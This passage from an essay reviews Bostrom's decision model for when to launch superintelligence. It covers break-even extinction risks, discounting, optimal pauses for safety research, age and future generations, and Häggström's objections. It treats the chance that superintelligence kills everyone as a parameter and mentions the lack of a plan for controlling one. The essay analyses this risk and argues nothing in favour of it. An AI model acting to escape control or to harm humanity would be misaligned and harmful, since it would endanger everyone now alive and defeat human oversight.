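If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases average life expectancy when:

- (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40
- 1 − *p* > 40/1,400, which is about 2.9%
- *p* < 97.1%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the comparison would be 60 years with it against 40 without it, and the break-even risk would be 33.3%. If each year after superintelligence were twice as good as a year now, that risk would rise to 66.7%, and the figure for the longer lifespan would rise to 98.6%.

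Even 33% is far above the 1% median limit in the small forum poll and the 10% risk in Kruger's vote. Someone who believes superintelligence would lengthen lives might still reject a 10% risk because they put less value on distant years, expect a safer route to the same cures, or care about more than the average lifespan of people now alive.

Bostrom calculates the break-even risk for people who care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3%, each year counts for about 3% less than the one before, so the 40 years are worth about 18 years today and the 1,400 years about 33. The longer lifespan is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, and the break-even risk falls to about 44%. At a discount rate of 1.5%, it is about 61%.

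People may also value extra years less when they already expect to have many. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. He allows for this by assuming, based on health research, that twice as many years are worth about 1.67 times as much. Someone with those values should reject the coin toss, since the highest risk of death they should accept to double their remaining lifespan is about 40%. But they should still accept a risk of about 93% for 1,400 years if they don't discount the future. A 10% risk would be too high only if the value of extra years fell off much faster than he assumes.

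### Waiting for a safer launch

If the only alternative considered is never building superintelligence, the case for building it now looks stronger than it is, because people could also wait while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's model, waiting reduces the risk of extinction, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year then reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. But if people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die in that year, and four-fifths of those would have survived an immediate launch. That is also 2% of the population, so the gain and the loss almost cancel out. Bostrom's model puts the best wait at eight months.

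| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 20%, with a 3% discount rate | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 50%, with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 29 years |
| 10% | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 9.4 years | wait 11.3 years |
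| 50% | wait 2.6 years | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 3.9 years |

When research makes almost no difference to the risk, waiting achieves little. When it removes half of the risk each year, a few years are enough. The waits are longest when research reduces the risk at a rate between these two, especially for people who discount the future, because they lose less by postponing a very long life.

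Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In several of his scenarios, the best pause at that point is 1.3 years, which is how long he assumes the fast research lasts. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly but be ready to pause before they release it fully.

The best time to launch also depends on whether researchers can find a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, which would let people wait much longer. Bostrom gives an example in which the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe launch.

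Small errors can matter in models like these. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. A correction in August 2025 reported that the code had missed cases in which some pause was best.

### Why age matters more when people can wait

An old person has fewer years to lose than a young one, so they should accept more risk. The difference is small if the choice is now or never and the prize is 1,400 years, because 10 years and 60 years are both tiny in comparison. Age matters more when the prize is smaller. For 20 extra years, a person with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, and a person with 10 years left up to 67%.

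How many years people have left also matters when waiting is possible. The next table shows this using Bostrom's assumptions, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and nobody discounts the future.

| Average years left | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Risk at which it is best to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 48% | 4 months |
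| 40 | 97.1% | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 95.7% | 13% | 13 years |

In the model, a person with 10 years left should want to launch almost immediately, while a person with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to just over a quarter of that level. The real gap is probably wider, because the model assumes that each person's chance of dying stays the same every year. Most young people's risk is very low for decades, so they lose even less by waiting than the model implies.

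Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as some ethical theories recommend, the best launch date overall moves earlier. People also care about each other, so a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they might prefer to hurry for hers, but Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

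Some people believe that a life of about 70 years is complete and that extra years add little. They would value the promise of 1,400 years much less, and would worry most about young people being killed before 70. Bostrom thinks this view mostly reflects how unpleasant old age is now. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value their remaining months, but it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years.

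A survey could test these predictions by recording age and health and offering each respondent both an immediate launch and a later, safer one. If older people accept more risk only when the safer launch is decades away, they are probably worried about missing the cures. If they accept more risk however long the delay, they may think they have less to lose.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's limits are so high mainly because he counts only people now alive. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, with 8 billion people alive at any time, those people would live a total of 800 trillion years. If superintelligence gave 1,360 extra years to each person now alive and nothing to anyone born later, it would add about 11 trillion years, or 1.4%. The maximum acceptable risk would then be about 1.3% instead of 97%.

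The acceptable risk goes back up if later generations also live longer because of the AI. Jones shows how much this matters by lowering his discount rate, which gives more weight to the distant future. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the lower rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI brings only wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI also halves the death rate.

The 91% depends partly on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, which doubles the population but doesn't make it keep growing. If the aim is to maximise total wellbeing, the highest acceptable extinction risk is then 50%. People who don't think a larger population is better would have no reason on these grounds to accept even that much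 risk.

These higher limits also assume that later generations would never get the cures without the gamble. If a safer route would deliver the cures 50 years later, the strongest reason to hurry is to save people who would otherwise die in the meantime.

Giving weight to future people doesn't have to reduce the limit to zero, because humanity might die out for other reasons while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. Bostrom's calculation supports the same point, since the centuries of extra life go to people alive at the time of the gamble.

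In *The Paradox of Doom*, a purely selfish person discounts the future by their own risk of death plus the risk of extinction, because either would end their life. A family that has enough children to replace those who die discounts only for the risk of extinction. With a 1% annual risk of death and a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, the selfish person's discount rate is 1.1% and the family's is 0.1%. Someone who thinks as a member of a family therefore has a much longer future to lose.

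Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different and that this could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

One of Bostrom's readers objected that, by his reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. The numbers partly support this. Suppose people who survived the launch had only a 5% chance of a cure that let them live 1,400 years, and otherwise lived the usual 40. They would live 108 years on average, so the same reasoning would justify up to a 63% risk of extinction.

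Bostrom answers that he would not argue this stance is correct, only that it may be one part of a sensible view. He also points out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. This is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't show that voters and governments are right.

### Averages and consent

Even among people now alive, an average can hide who gains and who dies. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the risk could also represent the share of the population expected to die at launch. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of 8 billion people and give the other 240 million a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The survivors would have 336 billion years of life left in total, compared with 320 billion for the whole population without a launch. Average life expectancy would rise by 5% even though the launch would kill 7.76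 billion people.

When a reader raised this problem, Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only that life expectancy would increase, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for people valuing extra years less, and he discusses giving more weight to those who are worst off. But the simple model's tables are headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers understandably took them to show how much risk is acceptable.

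Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery raises the question of consent. A surgeon can calculate the best date for an operation, but the patient can still refuse. One reader complained that Bostrom's patient has no such choice, and that the calculation ignores ordinary wishes such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that a patient can use the surgeon's calculation to decide, and so can whoever decides about AI, which keeps the calculation separate from the question of who has the right to act on it.

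Comparing the launch to an operation doesn't settle what to do when people disagree about the risk. In the age table, launching is best at a 48% risk for an older person and a 13% risk for a younger one, but there can be only one launch. Launching at the average of 19% would expose the young to more risk than is best for them and make the old wait too long.

Bostrom doesn't use his models to recommend a policy. He writes that nobody can simply choose the launch date, and that attempts to delay it could go wrong. Development might move to more secretive or less cautious countries, a temporary pause might become permanent, or governments might enforce the pause by authoritarian means. He also leaves out the interests of future generations and asks readers not to fixate on his exact numbers.

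### Häggström and the reader who would accept 1%

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) doesn't think those qualifications are enough. He reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He worries that policymakers will take the calculation literally.

In an exchange of comments with Häggström, a reader defended giving priority to people alive now. The reader wrote that people who are never born won't mind, whereas the sick are suffering now. The reader considered a 95% risk extreme, but would "absolutely" accept 1% and seriously consider 20%. The reader also thought a 1% risk was worth taking to give all current and future generations good lives of a thousand years.

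Häggström disagreed for three reasons. He thought that counting only people now alive leads to bizarre conclusions, that most ordinary people would dismiss this kind of calculation as crazy, and that developers should at least ask for their permission. He admitted that his evidence about ordinary people was anecdotal. The reader, who had no survey evidence either, suggested studying what people would accept and warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted.

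Häggström's remaining reason was that only a great deal of wishful thinking could put the risk as low as 1%, or even 20%, if anyone built superintelligence under present conditions. Here he disagrees about the odds, not about how much risk to take. If Häggström is right that the risk is above 20%, the reader's own limits give them a reason to oppose building it now.

The reader asked for a calculation to support such a high estimate. Häggström refused because he thought the uncertainty was so large that a calculation would only make his opinion look scientific. He added that the lack of a calculation doesn't show that the risk is low. He based his view on theoretical reasons to expect a superintelligence to be dangerous and on the lack of a convincing plan for controlling one. The reader understood this but was still uneasy about a high estimate that nobody could check or update.

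In principle, people can use the standard-gamble formula even when the odds are uncertain. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 60% can treat it as 31%. But the result depends on how much weight they give each possibility, and they may have little basis for choosing the weights.

Bostrom's model of safety tests starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one test in five. If you leave out any progress in safety, passing a single test reduces the average risk from 50% to about 20%, while failing raises it to about 80%. At the 3% discount rate, where the limit is 44%, passing one test could therefore reverse the decision. But the 20% depends on giving all seven levels equal weight at the start, which Bostrom assumed for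 convenience. He also notes that such tests usually couldn't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Kruger's voters and Häggström's reader would have to decide within that range.

Häggström and the reader agreed on more than their first comments suggest. The reader thought humanity might well not survive another thousand years without superintelligence, and liked Bostrom's comparison with a necessary operation. But the reader also believed the risk from AI was moderate to high, mainly because people might use it to cause a catastrophe, and that an operation should generally wait until it is safe.
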